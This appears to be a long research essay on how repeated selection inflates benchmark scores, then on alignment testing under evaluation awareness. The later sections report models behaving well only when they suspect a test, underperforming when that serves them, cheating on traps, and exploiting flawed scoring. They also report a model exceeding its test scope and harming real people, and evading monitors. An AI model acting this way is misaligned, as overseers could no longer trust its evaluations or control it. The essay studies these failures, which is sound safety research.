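In May 2025 OpenAI described how such a decision went wrong when it released an update to GPT-4o that was too eager to agree with users. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept this tendency in check. The company's evaluations generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's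 biggest mistake was to trust these results over the judgment of the people who had tried the model by hand. The A/B tests were probably a weak check, because they measured whether users liked the model, which is close to what the new reward encouraged.

A developer may start the next model from the weights of the last one or train it from scratch. Even when training from scratch, the developer reuses the data, code, settings and reward models that seemed to work, and the staff keep their opinions about why they worked. Whatever raised the score is therefore likely to be used again.

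### How close this is to artificial evolution

Developers compare far fewer models than an evolutionary search compares candidates. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately in one month. If one version in a thousand happened to contain a loophole, a set of 27 would have less than a 3% chance of including one. But training scores far more answers. To use invented but modest figures, a run with 10,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and ten passes through the set would score 1.6 million attempts, and a shortcut that appeared once in a thousand attempts would turn up about 1,600 times. The analogy with evolution is therefore weak for the choice between models and much stronger for training.

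Gradient training changes every weight in the direction that should raise the score, so it wastes fewer trials than random mutation. Developers also revise their training recipes to fix particular weaknesses. Both differences should make adaptation to a score faster than in artificial evolution. However, gradient updates raise only the score that the developer trains on. A benchmark kept out of training can influence the model only through people's decisions, which may depend on just one number per attempt.

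AI models inherit less reliably from their predecessors than offspring do in evolution, where they receive their parent's genome. When a developer trains the next model from scratch, it loses any advantage the last model got from a lucky random starting point. It keeps that advantage if the developer continues training from the chosen checkpoint instead. Fregonara and colleagues estimated that the starting point accounted for 16% to 28% of the effect of the settings they tuned, so this luck is a substantial part of what developers select.

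AI developers also go through fewer rounds of selection. A company releases perhaps a handful of major models a year, whereas Thompson's circuit took thousands of generations to evolve. This weakens the analogy too, though less than it seems, because companies use the same benchmarks and borrow each other's published methods. The field as a whole can therefore select models on a benchmark many times, even if no single company uses it often.

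Finally, people read what the models produce. Someone who watched Krcah's creatures could see immediately that they were toppling over, and a developer's staff can notice a fault that no score measures. This may be the most important protection that artificial evolution usually lacks during a run. It works only if the people reading the output can stop a release even when the scores look good, which is the point of Willison's complaint.

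### Why reusing a test leaks information

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. The usual guarantee for a test score assumes that nobody used the test to design the model. Suppose that a developer fixes *k* models in advance and then runs them all on a test with *n* items. The chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than *ε* is at most

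2*k* × exp(−2*ε*<sup>2</sup>*n*).

On a benchmark of 10,000 items, one model's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true figure with at least 95% confidence. If the developer tests 1,000 models, all their scores are within 2.3 points at the same confidence level. Testing many models therefore widens the margin of error surprisingly little, if the developer designs them without seeing any scores.

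The guarantee fails when the developer sees each score before designing the next model. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) distinguishes this adaptive use of a test set from ordinary use. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and someone can combine that information over many attempts. The following test has five yes-or-no questions, with three sets of random answers that each happened to score above half.

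| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Guess A | Yes | No | No | No | No | 3 |
| Guess B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Guess C | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Majority of A, B and C | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 4 |

The majority vote gets four answers right, even though nobody has looked at the questions. Each guess that scores above half matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages while the errors partly cancel.

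*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) tests a majority-vote attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which were used for the public leaderboard. If an attacker submitted 1,000 sets of random guesses, the best set would score about 52.6% on those 4,000. A majority vote among the 500 or so sets that scored above 50% would score about 61%. It would still score about 50% on the other 8,000 answers, because the leaderboard scores didn't depend on them.

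Their remedy, the Ladder, restricts what the leaderboard reveals. If a new entry beats the participant's previous best score by more than a set margin, the system publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant's published score can improve at most about 100 times, so someone who submits many more entries than that learns almost nothing from most of them.

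With an ordinary leaderboard, the error in the best score can grow like the square root of *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of answers in the test. Blum and Hardt proved an upper limit on the Ladder's error that grows like the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. If submissions rise from a thousand to a million on a test with 4,000 answers, the first expression becomes about 32 times as large, while the second grows by only 13%.

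They also tested whether the rule would distort an honest contest. Using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, they recomputed the leaderboard for 1,785 entries in a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder needs test data in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, because each account gets its own series of scores. Companies that share their results resemble one participant with many accounts. A more basic limitation is that developers can download many public benchmarks and run them privately, where nobody can impose a Ladder and they can see the result for every item as often as they like.

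### What happened when researchers built new tests

The theory describes how bad reuse could be if someone tried to exploit it. Two studies from 2019 are the best-known attempts to measure how bad it has been in practice.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers had competed on the original for almost a decade, often tuning their models on the same images they reported results for. The team collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had online workers check them under the original instructions. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, and 3 to 15 points lower on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images.

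At first sight this looks like severe adaptation to the old images. But later models had had more opportunity to adapt, so they should have lost the most, and instead they lost slightly less. The new ImageNet accuracy was roughly

1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scored 70% on the old test scored about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% scored about 68.6%, so a ten-point improvement on the old images corresponded to about eleven points on the new ones. The models' ranking hardly changed.

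Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. To test how much the choice of images could matter, they built two more test sets from the same pool. One contained the photographs that workers had most often matched to their category, and the models scored 2 points higher on it than on the original test. All three new sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed between them by up to 14 points. This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't prove it because, as they acknowledge, adaptation could also have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

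Kaggle's records avoid this difficulty. Kaggle splits each test set, usually at random, and participants see their scores on one part during the contest. The other part decides the winner, so it serves as a held-out test from the same source. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. They found little sign of adaptation, even in a contest with more than 35,000 entries. Among the top tenth of entries, where adaptation should be strongest, the two scores differed by about one percentage point at most in the largest contests examined closely.

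There was some effect. Statistical tests found more differences among the top entries than chance would produce, although these tests can detect tiny gaps when the test set is large. Most of the contests with big gaps had a faulty split or very few test items, in one case only 90. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

These results surprised people who knew the theory. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) discusses them under a heading about overfitting, surprisingly, not being the main issue. Blum and Hardt had already offered one explanation, that researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that the models in use may be too similar for selection to exploit their differences. If every model makes much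 the same mistakes on the test, choosing among them cannot favour those that scored well by luck.

More recent experiments support this, within limits. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models of 40 kinds and chose the settings for each kind either on separate data or on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. When every kind got this advantage, the rankings barely changed. Two pairs of neighbours swapped places, and the differences within both pairs were too small to rank them reliably. When only one kind got it at a time, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one other. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied the more common practice of choosing settings on separate validation data, and found that excessive tuning did no harm in about 60% of searches.

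Fregonara and colleagues drew their settings at random, and they point out that a search that uses each result to choose the next settings could produce larger gaps. Their experiment therefore measures the harm of picking the best of 30, which the theory predicts to be mild, but not the harm of adaptive revision. The Kaggle study is stronger evidence on adaptive revision because its participants revised their entries after seeing scores.

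These studies are good evidence that years of use don't necessarily make a benchmark worthless, but some of their conditions are out of date. The tasks had fixed correct answers and mostly thousands of test items, and the models learned from a training set supplied with the benchmark, not from the whole internet. Also, a fresh set of items can reveal only adaptation to the old items. If the scoring has a loophole, the fresh set has it too. For example, randomly splitting the libtiff tests that never checked the output of GenProg's patches would have shown no adaptation, because wrong patches would have passed both halves.

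### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, has no fixed set of questions to memorise. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site calculates each model's score from the votes. Singh and colleagues found that the site had let a few companies test several versions in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions this way shortly before it released Llama 4.

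To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average through luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, in which case choosing the higher scorer would also have improved the published model.

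The paper's simulations are less useful for judging the size of the gain, because the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The paper also discloses that many of its contributors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Neither problem affects the main argument, since publishing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result on average.

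Luck of this kind does not pass to the next model. "The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports an experiment that comes closer to heritable, test-specific adaptation. The researchers trained a model on different mixtures of data and measured how often it beat a rival on ArenaHard, a set of requests taken from Chatbot Arena. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when trained on no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, while the benefit on other tasks was limited. New requests arrive on the site every day, but they come from the same kind of user, so a model can adapt to what those users ask and prefer without having seen the requests it is tested on.

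### Leaked answers, faulty tests and selection

SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark can fail in ways that have little to do with reuse. It contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it, for two reasons.

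OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models did not solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the problems had tests that required details the description never mentioned. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

Some answers had also leaked into training data, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. Each could reproduce details of some original fixes. Given little more than a problem's identifier, Google's model reproduced the fix down to the line numbers. These examples show that the contamination is widespread, but not how much of the recent progress it explains, because OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks added to scores.

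Later scores add to the suspicion. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a top score of 97% in September 2026. If that score covers all 500 problems, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. It may have remembered the fixes, guessed the missing details from each project's conventions, or both. The audit may also have been too strict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes the research group's own version of the test, mentions an earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of the problems had errors.

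OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' scores on it then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Some were too strict, and others accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's history during the test. Epoch AI prevents this in its version of SWE-bench Verified by deleting all project history from after the problem was reported.

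All these faults make scores misleading, but they leave different evidence and need different repairs.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers in training data | The model can recite fixes it has not been shown | New problems, kept private |
| Copying during the test | Records of the run show the model reading the solution | Remove the solution from its reach |
| Tests that are too strict | Engineers find demands missing from the description | Correct or drop the problem |
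| Tests that are too lenient | Reviewers reject solutions that passed | Add checks |
| Adaptation through selection | Scores drop on new problems of the same kind, even without leaks | A new held-out test |

OpenAI's evidence concerns leaked answers and faulty tests, and doesn't show whether selection contributed. Selection could have contributed, because the benchmark has only 500 problems. At a true success rate of 80%, chance gives each score a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the top scorer among 27 equally good models could look up to 3.6 points better than it is. The real figure would be lower, since similar models tend to fail on the same problems. For comparison, the leading score had risen six points in the six months before OpenAI's announcement.

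Selection can also make a leak worse without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer compares two mixtures of training data that are equally good for programming, but one happens to include more of the benchmark's published fixes. The model trained on that mixture scores higher, so the developer uses the mixture for later models too. The developer could prevent this by filtering the benchmark's problems out of both mixtures before comparing them, or by using a private test.

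When tests are too lenient, people need to check the solutions that pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports one such check, and its title states the finding ("PRs" are proposed code changes). METR, which evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review solutions by five AI models to 95 of its problems, along with the original human fixes for comparison. The result resembles Qi and colleagues' finding about GenProg, although maintainers may also reject code that works, for example because it is hard to read.

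After a developer replaces a benchmark, the old one can still be useful. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets in reserve and, after each round, turning the latest test set into a validation set, which developers may tune on as much as they like. This deals with adaptation through selection, provided that the reserve sets stay private and their scoring is sound.

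## Alignment tests under repeated selection

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it admits that it could not finish a task. Developers reuse them as they do capability benchmarks, but a model that recognises an alignment test may be able to pass it by behaving well until the test is over, whereas recognising a maths test does not make the problems easier. A model that recognises it is being tested has evaluation awareness, whether or not it says so.

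### What inspection removes and what it leaves

Since December 2025, AI safety researchers have discussed an argument that applies the logic of selection to a model's motivations. A motivation here is only a tendency to choose actions that lead to a certain result. Reinforcement learning strengthens the tendencies behind high-scoring behaviour, but very different tendencies can produce the same behaviour during training. One model might pursue the reward itself. Another might have a set of habits that each score well on some kind of task. A third might pursue a long-term goal and score well in order to be released, because it can do little about that goal before then. Researchers call this third kind of model a schemer.

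Developers then select a second time by testing models, sometimes against what training rewarded. For example, they can offer a model a high reward for a harmful action and deliver the reward if the model takes that action. A model that pursues reward will take the offer, and the developers will retrain or discard it. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because failing the test could prevent its release.

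As an invented example, suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. In each round, 90% of the models with the intended motivations pass the tests, as do 20% of the models that pursue reward and 90% of the schemers.

| Kind of model | Before testing | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated as intended | 40 | 36 | 32.4 |
| Pursues reward | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Schemer | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |

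Two rounds of testing raise the share of models with the intended motivations from 40% to 76%, a large improvement. But the share of schemers also rises, from 10% to 19%, so there are still four well-motivated models for every schemer. More rounds will not change that ratio while both kinds pass equally often. If the tests wrongly fail a few more of the well-motivated models, so that 80% of them pass each round compared with 90% of the schemers, ten rounds reduce the ratio from 4:1 to about 1.2:1.

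Researchers who make this argument don't expect selection alone to determine how a model behaves. Training does not push behaviour all the way to the highest possible score. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some exploits that it would have rewarded, so what a model learned earlier from imitating human text still matters a great deal. A schemer also has to tell tests from real opportunities, and developers will catch one that does this badly. And if training penalises an exploit early, the model may never try a subtler version that would have gone unnoticed.

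One commenter also objected that developers now shape motivations directly, by training models on written descriptions of how they should behave, which fits poorly with a theory about rewards. The reply was that choosing such texts is also a selection process, though perhaps a complicated one. This preserves the theory but weakens it, because the more training methods it covers, the less it predicts about any of them. Another commenter disputed the claim that schemers are likely because so many long-term goals would lead to scheming. We learn little from counting possible goals unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn, and nobody has measured that.

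Two objections to the argument concern what happens after the inspection. If models keep learning after release, selection continues. Capable models may also change their goals by reflecting on them, which the argument leaves out. One of its proponents has since agreed that reflection might be the main influence on those goals.

Nobody knows how many real candidates are schemers, if any, so we cannot use the argument to estimate how dangerous iteration is. But a model needs some awareness of an inspection to pass it when it would otherwise fail, and researchers can measure that awareness.

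### Awareness that grew without alignment tests

In OpenAI's o3, evaluation awareness appeared before developers started using alignment tests, which suggests that selection on those tests was not its main cause. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

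This stage trained the model's capabilities and included no alignment scenarios. Even so, when researchers ran alignment tests on the checkpoints, the share of answers whose written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks, so the model had not simply started mentioning alignment tests everywhere.

A broader kind of reasoning, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, increased in both settings. The name comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game. Here it covers any reasoning about how the task is graded or overseen when nothing in the scenario has raised the subject. In one case, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its code. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily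 while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

The most likely explanation is that metagaming helps a model earn reward on ordinary tasks, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect. A model that works out what a grader will check can make sure to get those things right, and the habit then carries over to other scenarios. This need not involve cheating, and they saw very little successful exploitation of the scoring in this part of training. The o3 result therefore points to capability training rather than selection on alignment tests. Capability training still selects by a score, but keeping alignment tests out of training would not have prevented the metagaming.

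The model's reasoning also depended on the stakes in the scenario. Two versions of a question-and-answer test both identified the task as an evaluation, but one prompt stated that scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and the other stated that scoring below it would. Evaluation awareness grew significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to underperform.

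As metagaming increased during this stage, the rate of misbehaviour stayed high or rose in many of the alignment tests. OpenAI's later training, which included alignment training, changed the rates of metagaming and misbehaviour differently from test to test.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% to 58.3% | Not reported |
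| Underperforming on questions | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two explanations for the apparent success of the log test. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about grading. They are still working on a way to tell these apart. Counting mentions of grading is hard in any case, because the model's vocabulary changed during training. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" came to refer to oversight, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice.

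### Dating the growth in an open model

Outsiders cannot rerun the o3 analysis because OpenAI has not published the checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints from every stage of training for its open model, OLMo 3. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave these checkpoints 444 harmful or adversarial requests, eight times each. They used a second language model to check whether the reasoning mentioned that the request might be a test.

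| Stage | What the model learns from | Mentions of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large body of text | Close to none, about 1.2% at the end |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | High, with a slight decline |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | Sharp drop |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores on its own answers | Up by about half on average |

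The rise in the second stage seems to come from the examples. DeepSeek-R1, another company's model, wrote the safety-related ones, and 21% of its answers to a shared set of 6,735 prompts mentioned a test. OLMo therefore probably picked up the habit of mentioning tests by imitating DeepSeek-R1, without any test selecting for it. This has no close counterpart in artificial evolution, where a candidate gets its genome only from its own ancestors.

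The drop in the third stage is harder to explain. The preferred answers came from a third model and mentioned a test 8% of the time, against 1.6% for the rejected ones, so training on these pairs should have made the model mention tests more often. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that it mentioned them less because even the preferred answers mentioned tests much less often than the earlier examples had. That is plausible, but they did not check it.

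OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 allow a nearly controlled comparison of the reinforcement learning stage. They had the same training data and differ only in that OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3.1 mentions tests about twice as often, which agrees with the o3 result. The answers the model gave during that stage are not public, so Bharadwaj and Kirk could not see what the training had rewarded. They also note that OLMo's training differs a good deal from that of the leading models.

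Greater capability cannot explain the whole pattern, because awareness fell sharply during preference optimisation, when the model presumably did not become much less capable.

An earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that models mentioned a test in 3% to 6% of their answers, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers. Even at the top of both ranges, this would distort safety scores only slightly, raising the overall refusal rate by about one percentage point (6% of 18 is 1.1). The true effect may be smaller, because requests that look like tests are often ones a model would refuse anyway. Bharadwaj and Kirk allowed for this by comparing answers to the same request, and found that the effect tended to grow during reinforcement learning but varied a lot between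 checkpoints.

### Training on prompts that resemble the tests

Unlike the o3 and OLMo examples, Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, provide a case of a developer training on something close to its own alignment tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on prompts that resembled its tests, but did not do so with Claude Opus 4.5. For Sonnet 4.5, the tests therefore came close to being a training signal, rather than only a filter on finished models.

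Training of this kind rewards good behaviour in scenarios that look staged. A model could raise its score equally by behaving well in general or by behaving well only when a scenario looks staged. This case points more directly than any other evidence to the developer's use of tests as a source of evaluation awareness. But it is only one case, and the two models differ in many other ways.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much awareness of being tested improves a model's results. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* discusses a system card passage in which the company suppressed one internal pattern linked to recognising tests and then repeated its automated audits. The model, which is newer than Opus 4.5, mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing other patterns, including random ones, had much smaller effects. So awareness improved this model's audit results, although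 other signs of a test may have been left in place.

With the pattern suppressed, Opus 4.5 misbehaved more than it normally did but less than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 therefore did better on these audits than Sonnet 4.5 without training on similar prompts, so Anthropic does not seem to have prevented a good result by leaving such prompts out.

### Whether better scores carry over

Training experiments give more direct evidence on whether improvement on one test extends to others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways. Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits, which is test-specific adaptation. Broader training did better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on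 documents about how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

The narrow training failed because it did not require the model to behave well in other situations. A trick tied to the test's format would not have helped the model give advice, because giving advice is so different from facing the dilemma oneself.

Using several tests at once may have a similar benefit. An August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers (AI agents that do alignment research) found that optimising for several safety benchmarks also improved results on one that was held out. A shortcut that works on one benchmark is less likely to work on all of them. But if all the benchmarks, including the held-out one, use scenarios that look artificial, a model that behaves well only in such scenarios would pass them all.

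*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, from a collaboration with OpenAI, reports that training models against a single type of covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule, reduced covert actions well beyond the training cases. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for a smaller model, o4-mini. The share of answers that mentioned a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini, and the researchers think this probably explains part of the drop in covert actions.

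After training, 4.5% of o3's answers mentioned a test. If this rate and the rate of covert actions cover the same answers, stated awareness can account for at most about 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is about 5.5 of 8.4 points. Most of o3's improvement must then have some other cause, which could include awareness that the model did not state.

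The same question applies to monitors, which are programs or models that watch another model for bad behaviour. One small study found that training a model against one monitor can also make monitors kept out of training worse at catching it. This makes sense if the monitors look for much the same signs. In that case, keeping a monitor out of training protects it only partly, and one that works very differently from the training monitor should remain more effective.

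### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the system card. Evaluation awareness makes that rating harder to assess than it was for earlier models.

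cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains how Anthropic measured it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge gave it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

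Cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect that awareness of being tested had on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because the effect could go either way. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise accept, or it might decide that the situation isn't real and comply.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not conflict with Anthropic's 43%, which counts only cases where that thought was linked to a choice. Suspicion this frequent could turn even a small effect on each answer into a large distortion of the results. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 responds as strongly as the worst case from the Goodfire study, where suspicious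 answers were 18 points more likely to be refusals, but a model that did and was suspicious 96% of the time would appear about 17 points safer than it is.

One informal experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

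On a larger set of planted traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task whose scoring had real flaws, the model exploited them, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. If they hold up, the improvement is mostly limited to traps the model can recognise, which is what adaptation to the test would produce.

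In the Avida case, organisms evolved to hold back during the test because selection outside it rewarded the opposite behaviour. Training tasks with flawed scoring could have a similar effect on language models, because they reward exploits that alignment tests penalise. Nothing published about Fable 5.2 establishes that this happened.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

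Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its true objective raised success substantially, and telling them a false one lowered it. This may explain why one sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since peralice's line said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hinted at the objective. The finding also means that how often a model suspects a test is a poor guide to how far off its results are, or in which direction.

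### Making tests look like ordinary use

One remedy is to remove the signs that distinguish a test from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a simple method in which developers take real conversations with a recently deployed model, strip out identifying details, keep the opening of each, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then look for known kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI reports that this realistic context seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly.

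This is easy to believe because Schoen and Nitishinskaya found much less metagaming in real use than in the alignment tests. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, while the rates in the alignment tests were often above 50%.

Simulated deployment is weakest on rare events. If a model did something dangerous once in a million conversations, a simulation of 100,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including an example. A targeted test can create the dangerous situation, which is why OpenAI treats the two methods as complementary. Simulated deployment may also miss problems that develop over many steps of the new model's own work, because the new model writes only one reply in each conversation and an older model wrote the earlier ones.

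When developers test models on user conversations, they can draw a fresh sample after each revision, because users start new conversations every day. Repeated selection therefore cannot adapt a model to particular conversations. The graders stay the same, however, so new samples will not reveal bad behaviour that the graders overlook.

Developers can also make targeted tests more realistic. Of the five benchmarks that Bharadwaj and Kirk used, Fortress had the most realistic and detailed requests, and the model mentioned a test least often on it. But mentions on Fortress more than doubled over the reinforcement stage, while the average across the benchmarks rose by about half, so realism may give less protection as training goes on.

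Experts also disagree about whether honeypots, tests that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved, provide meaningful evidence. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists for UK AISI and found no agreement on this question.

A completely realistic test can do real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how UK AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, internet access while testing its hacking skills. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

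Anthropic later put two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, through a simulated version of the incident, and they behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or recognition of the test. More runs of the same simulation would not settle this, because a model would do well whether it had improved or had only recognised the test. Suppressing the internal signs of test awareness, as Anthropic did in its audits, could help separate the two explanations.

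### Keeping tests out of revision

A developer can easily keep an alignment test out of training, but any response to a failed test still influences the next model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a version that begins after release, in which developers catch a model misbehaving, turn the incident into a test, and revise the model until it passes. Because this covers only the incidents developers catch, it may favour models that misbehave only where they are not observed.

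A more workable rule is to reserve some tests for the release decision, as with capability benchmarks. An outside tester could hold them and report only as much detail as the decision requires, much as Blum and Hardt's Ladder does. However, developers need details to fix a dangerous fault. No published experiment compares models developed with and without such a rule, so the case for it rests on theory and evidence from other fields.

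Developers can also monitor models in real use, where there is no separate test to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Of these methods, monitoring is closest to the fix that finally worked in Avida, but monitoring a language model has to rely on the model's actions and written reasoning.

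Alignment tests are becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on their work, says that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and that in simulations they more often get past monitors that see only their actions. It adds that models sometimes behave differently when a monitor is present. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.
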